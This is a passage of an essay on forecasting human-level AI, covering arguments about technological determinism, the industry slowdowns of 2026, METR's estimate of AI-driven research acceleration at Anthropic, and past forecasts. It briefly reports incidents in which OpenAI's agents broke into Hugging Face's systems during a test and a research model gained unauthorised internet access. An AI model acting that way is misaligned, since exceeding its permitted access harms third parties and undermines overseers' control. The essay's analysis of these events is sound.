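Copying therefore probably explains much of the short gap, though nobody has measured how much. Followers also need their own skill and compute to keep up. In an essay about where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not help the Chinese government catch up. In giving this advice, Anthropic assumes that the leaders' choices affect when followers catch up.

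### Drago's counterexamples

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago responds to Mechanize's founders with cases in which people could have built something but didn't, or built it before it was profitable. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to keep workers useful, so he, like Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the debate.

Drago's best historical case is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and the Maya, put wheels on toys but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals suited to pulling one. He replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. The Incas had domesticated llamas but used them only to carry loads on their backs.

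He also cites renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for wind and solar power while coal was still cheaper, which sustained the industry until it could compete. He thinks developers could do the same for AI that assists people. This is partly because such tools have more potential customers than tools for replacing staff, so their makers would learn faster. But if automation comes first, many of those customers will have lost the income to pay for them.

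| Example | Did people change the date? | Did they change what finally arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Carts in Mesoamerica | Yes, by centuries | No, since the Spanish brought them |
| Roman concrete, lost for nearly two millennia | Yes | No |
| Renewable energy | Probably, by many years | Partly: the mix of power stations |
| The Moon landing | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's start as a non-profit | Probably | Nobody knows yet |

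The examples are much better evidence that people can change when a technology arrives than that they can change where its development leads. Drago objects that the Aztecs' descendants received the wheel from others rather than inventing it. This is true and important for an isolated society, but it matters less for AI, because a method that works in one country can reach the rest within months. His claim that the choices of Google and OpenAI brought general AI decades closer is harder to accept. His evidence is that experts now expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020, but they would also have moved their forecasts earlier if AGI had always been going to arrive early and they had been slow to notice.

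He also says that Mechanize's view cannot be falsified. Its founders limit their claim to technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. If a technology arrives early with no market behind it, as the Moon rocket did, they can say it offered no such advantage, and they can say the same about anything that people could build but haven't. The criticism is fair as long as they judge the advantage after the fact. They could answer it by naming a technology that offers such an advantage now and predicting the year by which someone will build it. Merton's argument about discoveries made only once also needs a prediction made in advance, since a critic can never show that nobody else would have made them.

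### Valuable technologies that people left alone

Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected cases of restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Other AI Impacts researchers later examined several technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but did not, such as geoengineering to cool the planet.

One of Grace's cases is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. In the late 1960s, doctors reported that three children had developed rheumatic fever after receiving an experimental vaccine. American regulators then barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. A vaccine would have saved many lives and been worth a great deal of money, but no other country produced one. She also lists human genetic modification, which researchers in most countries have barely pursued. When a scientist in China edited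 the genes of babies, the Chinese authorities imprisoned him.

This list has the opposite bias from Ogburn and Thomas's, because Grace was looking for restraint. It still refutes the strongest version of determinism, in which anything valuable appears soon after it becomes possible. It doesn't show that people can give up a technology permanently, since half a century is a short time and regulators eventually allowed the vaccine trials again. But a thirty-year delay would be enough to make most AI timelines wrong.

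However, people may find it much harder to go without AI than without a strep vaccine, because a country that lacked the vaccine did not risk losing a war or its export markets to one that had it.

### When competition makes an outcome look inevitable

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, explained this difference in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that people do choose their technologies, but that some choices leave a society weaker in economic and military competition. Societies that adopt whatever makes them richer or stronger tend to outgrow those that refuse, conquer them or be imitated by them. Over centuries and across continents, technology therefore appears to have followed its own path.

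On this account, a technology is less inevitable where competition is weak, because people have more freedom to refuse it or choose another form of it. After unifying Japan in the early seventeenth century and restricting foreign trade, the Tokugawa shoguns limited gunmaking, and Japanese firearms changed little for two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army. Drago argues against determinism by pointing out that many societies never developed a state because they lacked the kind of competition that produces one, but Dafoe would predict this.

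Dafoe's account also suggests that people could regain control by reducing the competition. An agreement can do that if each side can check that the others are keeping it. Without checks, it can fail badly, as it did when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them.

Competition depends on what people believe about their rivals as well as what those rivals do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology executives spent years promoting the idea of a race with China. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, attended Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". If such campaigns helped create the pressure to compete, that pressure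 is partly the result of people's choices, but any one company would still find it hard to ignore.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that technology follows money but concludes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because laws help determine what makes money. This is compatible with Dafoe's theory within one country, where a government can bind every competitor at once, but no government can do the same to companies abroad.

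### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that closely fits Dafoe's theory. It warns that automated research could speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to control it, and says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,386 employees who have signed it include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

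Companies then slowed some of their own work anyway, mostly for security reasons. During a test that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
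| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, but GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, from 30 November | Use of each new model to help build the next | 14 days per model |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports the August pause, during which OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI says the new security standards came at great cost and delayed its research. The September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) puts the restart on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day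 pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

Anthropic's delay is the better evidence that a company can choose to wait despite competition. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had gone public that month, so it was also disappointing new shareholders.

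But all these delays were short. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a six-week delay amounts to less than two points, which is too small to distinguish from the usual gaps between releases. Much other work also continued during the pauses. The pauses are good evidence that companies can stop for weeks, but not that they could stop for years.

Rivals further limit how long one company's pause can delay progress. Suppose the leading company is a year from some milestone and its closest rival is three months behind. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the world reaches the milestone six weeks late. If the leader pauses for a year and the rival works independently, the rival gets there first and the delay is only three months. In general, the delay is the length of the pause or the size of the gap, whichever is smaller.

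Copying changes this result. Suppose the rival can advance at full speed only while it has the leader's work to copy, and at half speed afterwards. It catches up after three months, then needs two more years to reach the milestone. The leader resumes work after its one-year pause and gets there first, so the world waits up to a year longer. The delay to human-level AI from a pause by the leaders therefore depends heavily on how much of their followers' progress comes from copying.

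### Proposals for a longer delay

Amodei wants a longer delay than any company has yet tried. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He also conceded that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

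On 30 November Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines possible legislation. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that included everyone, which is the most informative case if China is the obstacle. thezvi argues that if Amodei would oppose even that pause, competition is not his main reason.

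One of Amodei's proposals is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build its successors. This would probably delay progress by much less than the length of the wait, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last. Work that takes 90 days with the old model would take 75 with the new one, so a 90-day wait would delay progress by 15 days per generation. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by little more than two days. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 45 days and seven days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delays when AI was speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei wants it to have the most effect.

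OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay that OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second. In the essay, OpenAI calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

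Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Every developer can use the argument as long as any other continues, so fear of AI can speed up the competition as easily as slow it.

Some of these proposals are more about what kind of AI gets built than when it arrives. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban on machines far beyond human ability might leave the date of human-level AI almost unchanged, even if every country enforced it.

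The American government has refused to slow development. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. That month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could one day help each side check on the other. Companies have kept releasing models. By early December, thezvi was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with new models from Google and Anthropic.

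A forecaster can reasonably add a few weeks to her timeline for the voluntary measures so far. She should weight the year or two that Amodei hopes for by the probability of the law or agreement that would produce it. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an agreement that adds eighteen months, her average date moves later by less than four months.

### What a longer slowdown would reveal

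Historians could test the claim about dates without waiting for AI. They would draw a random sample of technologies, regardless of how many people invented each one, and estimate the delay between when its last prerequisite became available and when someone first built it. Prerequisites would be a good guide to dates if most delays were under five years, but not if many lasted decades, as with the light-emitting diode. The sample would still miss inventions that nobody has made, so the historians would also need a list, written at some past date, of things engineers then thought feasible.

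For AI, the best test would be for the leading American companies to pause their most advanced training for a year and let outsiders confirm it. At recent rates of progress, a rival three months behind scores about four points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rival that works independently should catch up to where the leaders stopped after three months and finish the year about 11 points above it, while one that depends entirely on copying should stall at about the leaders' level. The result would be harder to interpret if the rival responded to the pause by spending much more, or if it hired engineers who left the paused companies.

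## What changes when AI does part of the research

People did nearly all the research behind the trends that forecasters extend. If AI does a large part of it, progress could speed up without companies hiring more researchers, and each better model could speed it up again. A forecaster who extended the old trend would then predict too late a date for human-level AI. But discoveries probably get harder as the field advances, and researchers need expensive chips to test them, so the extra research might do little more than keep progress at its old pace.

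The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI. Outsiders can check little of the evidence, but the estimate has led several forecasters to bring their dates forward.

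### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

Economists often model research with one equation. Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI's algorithms, and *R* the effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *A* is

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *c* *R*^λ *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If it is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth that a given effort produces.

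When people do the research, *R* depends on budgets and hiring, and it has to keep rising for *A* to grow at a steady rate, as Bloom and his colleagues found for chips. When AI does the research, *R* also depends on *A*. In the simplest case *R* rises in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. With β = 1, the equation gives these results:

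| λ | Effect of each doubling of *A* on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Raises it by about 15% | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | None | 10 years |
| 0.7 | Lowers it by about 19% | 30 years |

In the top row, *A* would become infinite in less than eight years. That cannot happen, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but a lot could change first. Nobody has measured λ or β for AI precisely enough to say which row applies.

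### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need compute, because they test most ideas by training models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In it, the pace of progress in software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research and development. Doubling the labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast. To double the pace without more compute, a company would need about three and a half times as much labour.

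Scarce compute can therefore stop the loop from accelerating growth. Suppose λ is 1.2 and β is 1, as in the top row of the table, but AI increases labour while compute stays the same. With the formula in place of *R*, the exponent on *A* from extra labour falls from 1.2 to 0.66. That is less than β, so each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate by about 21 per cent.

A company can keep the loop going by buying compute as fast as its AI improves, if it can find the money, chips and electricity. Better AI could also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, and more efficient algorithms make some experiments cheaper. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some improvements show their full value only at large scale, so researchers cannot shrink every experiment.

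The formula may also overstate how much labour can contribute, because it assumes that more researchers can always make up for less compute, at least partly. If every idea needed a fixed amount of compute to test, adding researchers would achieve nothing once all the chips were busy.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes much of what they found. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.

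Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

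The measured acceleration depends on whether the newest models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of its unreleased models between July and October. An earlier Anthropic document, which did not include all of them, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

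Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate also depends on how METR analysed the tests, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One explanation METR offers for the lower figure is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, in which case some of the acceleration would end once it caught up.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, for a different reason. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability (described in Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge whether that evidence rebuts Ord's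 argument.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Still, anyone who uses the estimate is relying mostly on METR's judgement.

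### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The timing is consistent with this guess, since progress seems to have accelerated around when Anthropic's model Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. One researcher told METR that colleagues found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

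METR gave little weight to staff polls, in which employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour with the same compute would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, above even METR's upper figure. The employees may have exaggerated, or they may be much faster at some parts of their work while other parts hold them back. Redwood Research's earlier essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was worth even a fourfold speedup of Anthropic's staff.

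Tadepalli, an economist, had tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but became convinced that the acceleration was real. On 28 November, however, he argued that AI's share of it falls below half when you count the compute used for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has good reason to give them more chips. If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles in speed, but the extra labour alone would make it only 1.46 times as fast. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because companies also use a lot of compute for experiments.

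One could still credit AI with the whole increase, since Anthropic would not have wanted the extra chips without it. But forecasters need to separate the effect of AI from that of the chips, because if much of the acceleration came from research compute, Anthropic must keep buying more of it to get the same effect again.

Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, a doubling would not show that the loop can sustain itself. AI's share of the research has recently gone from very little to a lot, so *R* may have risen much faster than *A*. If λ were only 0.7 and research got no harder, progress would double in speed if AI made total research effort 2.7 times as large. But once AI was doing most of the work, effort could rise only as fast as the AI improved, and growth would start to slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about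 this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### Measures the companies publish

Anthropic has an index of how much research its models do. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

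This is a rapid change, but it cannot account for a doubling on its own. If Claude's 26 per cent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the staff would get about 1.35 times as much done. Most of the effect would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent. Anthropic's researchers told METR the same, although METR also saw signs that AI would soon do more of the work alone.

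Code is easier to count than research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still infers that AI coding tools had more than doubled output per researcher at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree. Eight times as much code would double a researcher's output if, for example, output rose with the cube root of the code she writes.

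The inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as before, which has become hard to believe. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The figure seems to have risen about fivefold in a single quarter, though the baselines for the two quarters differ somewhat, but Anthropic's models did not start improving five times as fast.

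OpenAI publishes less about its overall pace. In September it said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. These results show which tasks AI can do, but not how much sooner the next model will arrive.

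Anthropic had also promised stronger security once AI helped it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it in July. METR calculated from the company's private figures that Anthropic was making 1.97 years of progress in one, and the data are too uncertain to distinguish that from two. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its sale of shares, that it has crossed the threshold.

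### Objections that came before METR's estimate

The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. For example, the ratings of chess programs have risen by roughly the same amount each time computers became several times faster.

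This last argument is a serious problem for the loop. The simple model assumes research effort rises in proportion to *A*. If AI's usefulness as a researcher rises only with the logarithm of *A*, the growth rate must eventually fall whatever λ is, as long as discoveries get harder at all. But a small gain in performance can help researchers a lot. A model that finishes a day's programming without a mistake may score only slightly better than one that fails near the end, yet it saves someone a day's work.

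METR's estimate is evidence against people who expected AI to have little effect on research in 2026. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and he now says he was seriously wrong. The estimate is weaker evidence against Thorstad, and does not refute him, because he was writing about whether growth could keep accelerating for a long time.

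Progress also seemed to have accelerated for another reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI's abilities and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. A change like this can speed up progress for years even if AI does none of the research.

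*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, examines whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, which METR's figure doesn't settle. METR published a summary of the paper's lessons in July, before Anthropic had trained most of the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. In September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His criticism also predates METR's estimate, but it concerns a different company and tasks that are closer to real research than most of those in Anthropic's index. The type of task matters because progress on well-specified tasks could double while progress on open-ended research barely changed.

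### From METR's estimate to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

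Lifland and colleagues first worked out the part of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, and put it at a factor of 1.7. This is about 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). An acceleration of this size requires more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because compute does not increase automatically along with labour. By Greenblatt's formula, it would take about 2.6 times as much labour.

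They then returned to their forecasting model, which simulates many possible futures. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, it had given less than a 4 per cent chance to so large an effect by November 2026. They discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate and looked at when a superhuman researcher arrived in the rest. They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
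|---|---|
| Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| AI's judgement about research keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on research per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

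The claim that AI is responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up is the step most open to doubt. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for half of the speed-up, AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.14, roughly the least Greenblatt had expected. If progress is three times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up, the factor is about 2.4. METR's public evidence is compatible with much of this range.

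The filtering also magnifies any error in that figure. It retains unusual simulations produced by a model that had just made a poor prediction, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the prediction was wrong. If AI coding tools brought a large one-time gain, the remaining simulations will accelerate too quickly.

The simpler methods depend less on METR's 80 per cent, but they need an estimate of how much progress remains. Suppose that in November 2026 a superhuman researcher is three years away at the old pace. It would arrive in early 2029 if progress stayed 1.4 times as fast, or in spring 2028 if it stayed twice as fast. To arrive by the end of 2027, progress would have to average about 2.6 times the old pace. A forecaster can therefore accept METR's central estimate and still reject 2027, unless she also thinks that little progress remains to be made or that progress will accelerate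 further.

A superhuman AI researcher might be poor at work unrelated to AI, so it would not necessarily be human-level AI. The group's members give chances of 35 to 65 per cent that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually every task and be able to automate all white-collar work.

### How the acceleration fits each view of progress

METR's findings partly fit the view that technology advances through many small improvements made for profit. Researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and each use saves a little time. The profit motive is also clear in Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

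But the result weakens two arguments for late dates. Hanson's 2012 estimate assumed a steady pace, and even a lasting 1.4-fold acceleration would shorten it considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take years to adopt new technology, but an AI company can use its own model as soon as it works, often months before customers see it. The result weakens their point about bottlenecks less, because a faster programmer still has to wait for experiments.

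People who think technology follows its own path will interpret AI's role in research differently depending on what they think keeps technology on that path. Kurzweil's equations already included this kind of feedback, so he can treat AI systems that do research as the next stage of the same process. A forecaster who ties progress to the calendar alone has more difficulty explaining why Anthropic seems to have made about two years of progress in one. She could answer that this was one company catching up, and that the industry-wide trend has changed less.

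If commitment sets the pace of progress, research compute may matter more than any other part of METR's account. Mint reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. If AI can supply almost unlimited labour, how much of that labour is useful will depend on how many experiments a company can afford to run. Tadepalli concludes that regulation limiting research compute would be an effective way to slow progress.

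Someone who thinks AI research still lacks a basic idea has less reason to change her forecast. Claude can help researchers try ten ideas in the time they once needed for one, which is valuable when a test quickly shows which idea works. Expert systems passed many such tests in the 1980s, but faster programmers would have written more rules without finding out why the method stopped working. METR's estimate would change her forecast much more if AI had also begun to choose the research problems.

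## How forecasts from each view have fared

Few of the dates forecast for human-level AI have passed. The best-known of those came from people who extended trends in computer hardware, and human-level AI did not arrive by any of them. Forecasts of what AI would be able to do by 2025 and 2026 mostly underestimated how fast it would progress.

| Forecast | View behind it | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
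|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Hardware trend | 2010 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Hardware trend | By 2023 | Wrong, though his outer limit of 2030 is still open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Hardware trend | 2029 | Open |
| Hanson, 2012 | Small steps | At least a century away | Open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Mixed | 2052 (median) | Open |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Mixed | 2027 | Open |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A chosen goal | An automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own account |

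OpenAI's target is the only forecast in the table that has come true, but OpenAI chose the target, did the work and judged the result. A company can also forecast its own work, which it controls, more easily than an outsider can forecast the whole field.

### Dates from hardware trends

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* put human-level AI at about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to perform 10¹³ operations a second, his estimate at the time of the brain's speed. (His later dates were for cheaper computers.) Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), and sooner by some measures, since Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10¹³ in 2002. But nobody knew how to program such a machine to think. Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake in 1999, when, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself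 far beyond people.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has three years left, but one prediction behind it has already failed. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in late 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second at standard precision, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ at the lower precision that neural networks can use. Per $1,000, that is 50 to 200 times fewer than he predicted.

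Kurzweil also expected researchers to develop the software by copying brains. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, companies will probably have reached it by spending billions of dollars training language models. He would then deserve credit for the date but little for the explanation, and getting the date right would not make his method more reliable for his 2045 forecast.

### Hanson's centuries

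Hanson based his estimate of at least a century on how far each subfield of AI had moved in twenty years. The estimate cannot be fully checked until the 2100s, but parts of it can be checked sooner. Claire Cardie's answer for language implied that the subfield would reach human level in about the 2090s. Language models already translate, summarise and answer questions better than most people, so the subfield has moved much faster than a steady pace would allow.

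Hanson's other measure, AI's share of the world's income, is still small, as his view implies, but it is now growing faster than his view implies. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the world economy. But 80,000 Hours reports that their combined revenue had grown at an annualised rate of 700 per cent over the previous six months.

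The view that progress comes in small steps has held up better than Hanson's predicted dates. Christiano, who argued for smooth progress against Yudkowsky in 2021, wrote in March 2026 that AI was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, apparently meaning that he had given progress this fast only about a 10 per cent chance. Progress has been fairly smooth, as he expected, but much faster.

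### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that drew on several views of progress. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a single model whose effects would match those of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's guide to the report explains that she split this into two questions: how much compute the training would need with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

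For the compute, Cotra took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and tried several ways of counting what it took to produce one. She called these biological anchors:

- The lifetime anchor counts the calculations that a brain performs from birth to the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor counts the calculations of all animals since neurons first appeared, on the assumption that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm.
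- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as human DNA has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does as much work per second as a brain. They differ in how long the model must wait to learn whether it did something well. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the examples of a slot machine, which takes a second to pay out, and a new company, which may take ten years.

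Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were too low. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP.

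Together these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI used roughly 10²³ calculations to train GPT-3 in 2020. If a model needs *F* calculations and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, the wait in years from 2020 is

*t* = log(*F*/10²³) / log *g*.

The table applies this formula to each anchor, leaving out Cotra's limits on growth and the faster rise in spending she expected before 2025. The last column replaces her growth rate with 10.7-fold, the rate that later data suggest.

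| Anchor | Calculations needed | Weight | Year at 2.5-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, waits of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, waits of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, waits of up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2055 | 2034 |
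| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2065 | 2037 |

Cotra's full model gave about an 8 per cent chance by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052. At her growth rate, the choice of anchor moves the date by more than three decades. At the faster rate it moves the date by 12 years, so the comparison with the brain matters much less. (The last column is probably too early for the larger anchors, because companies cannot keep raising their spending so quickly through the 2030s.)

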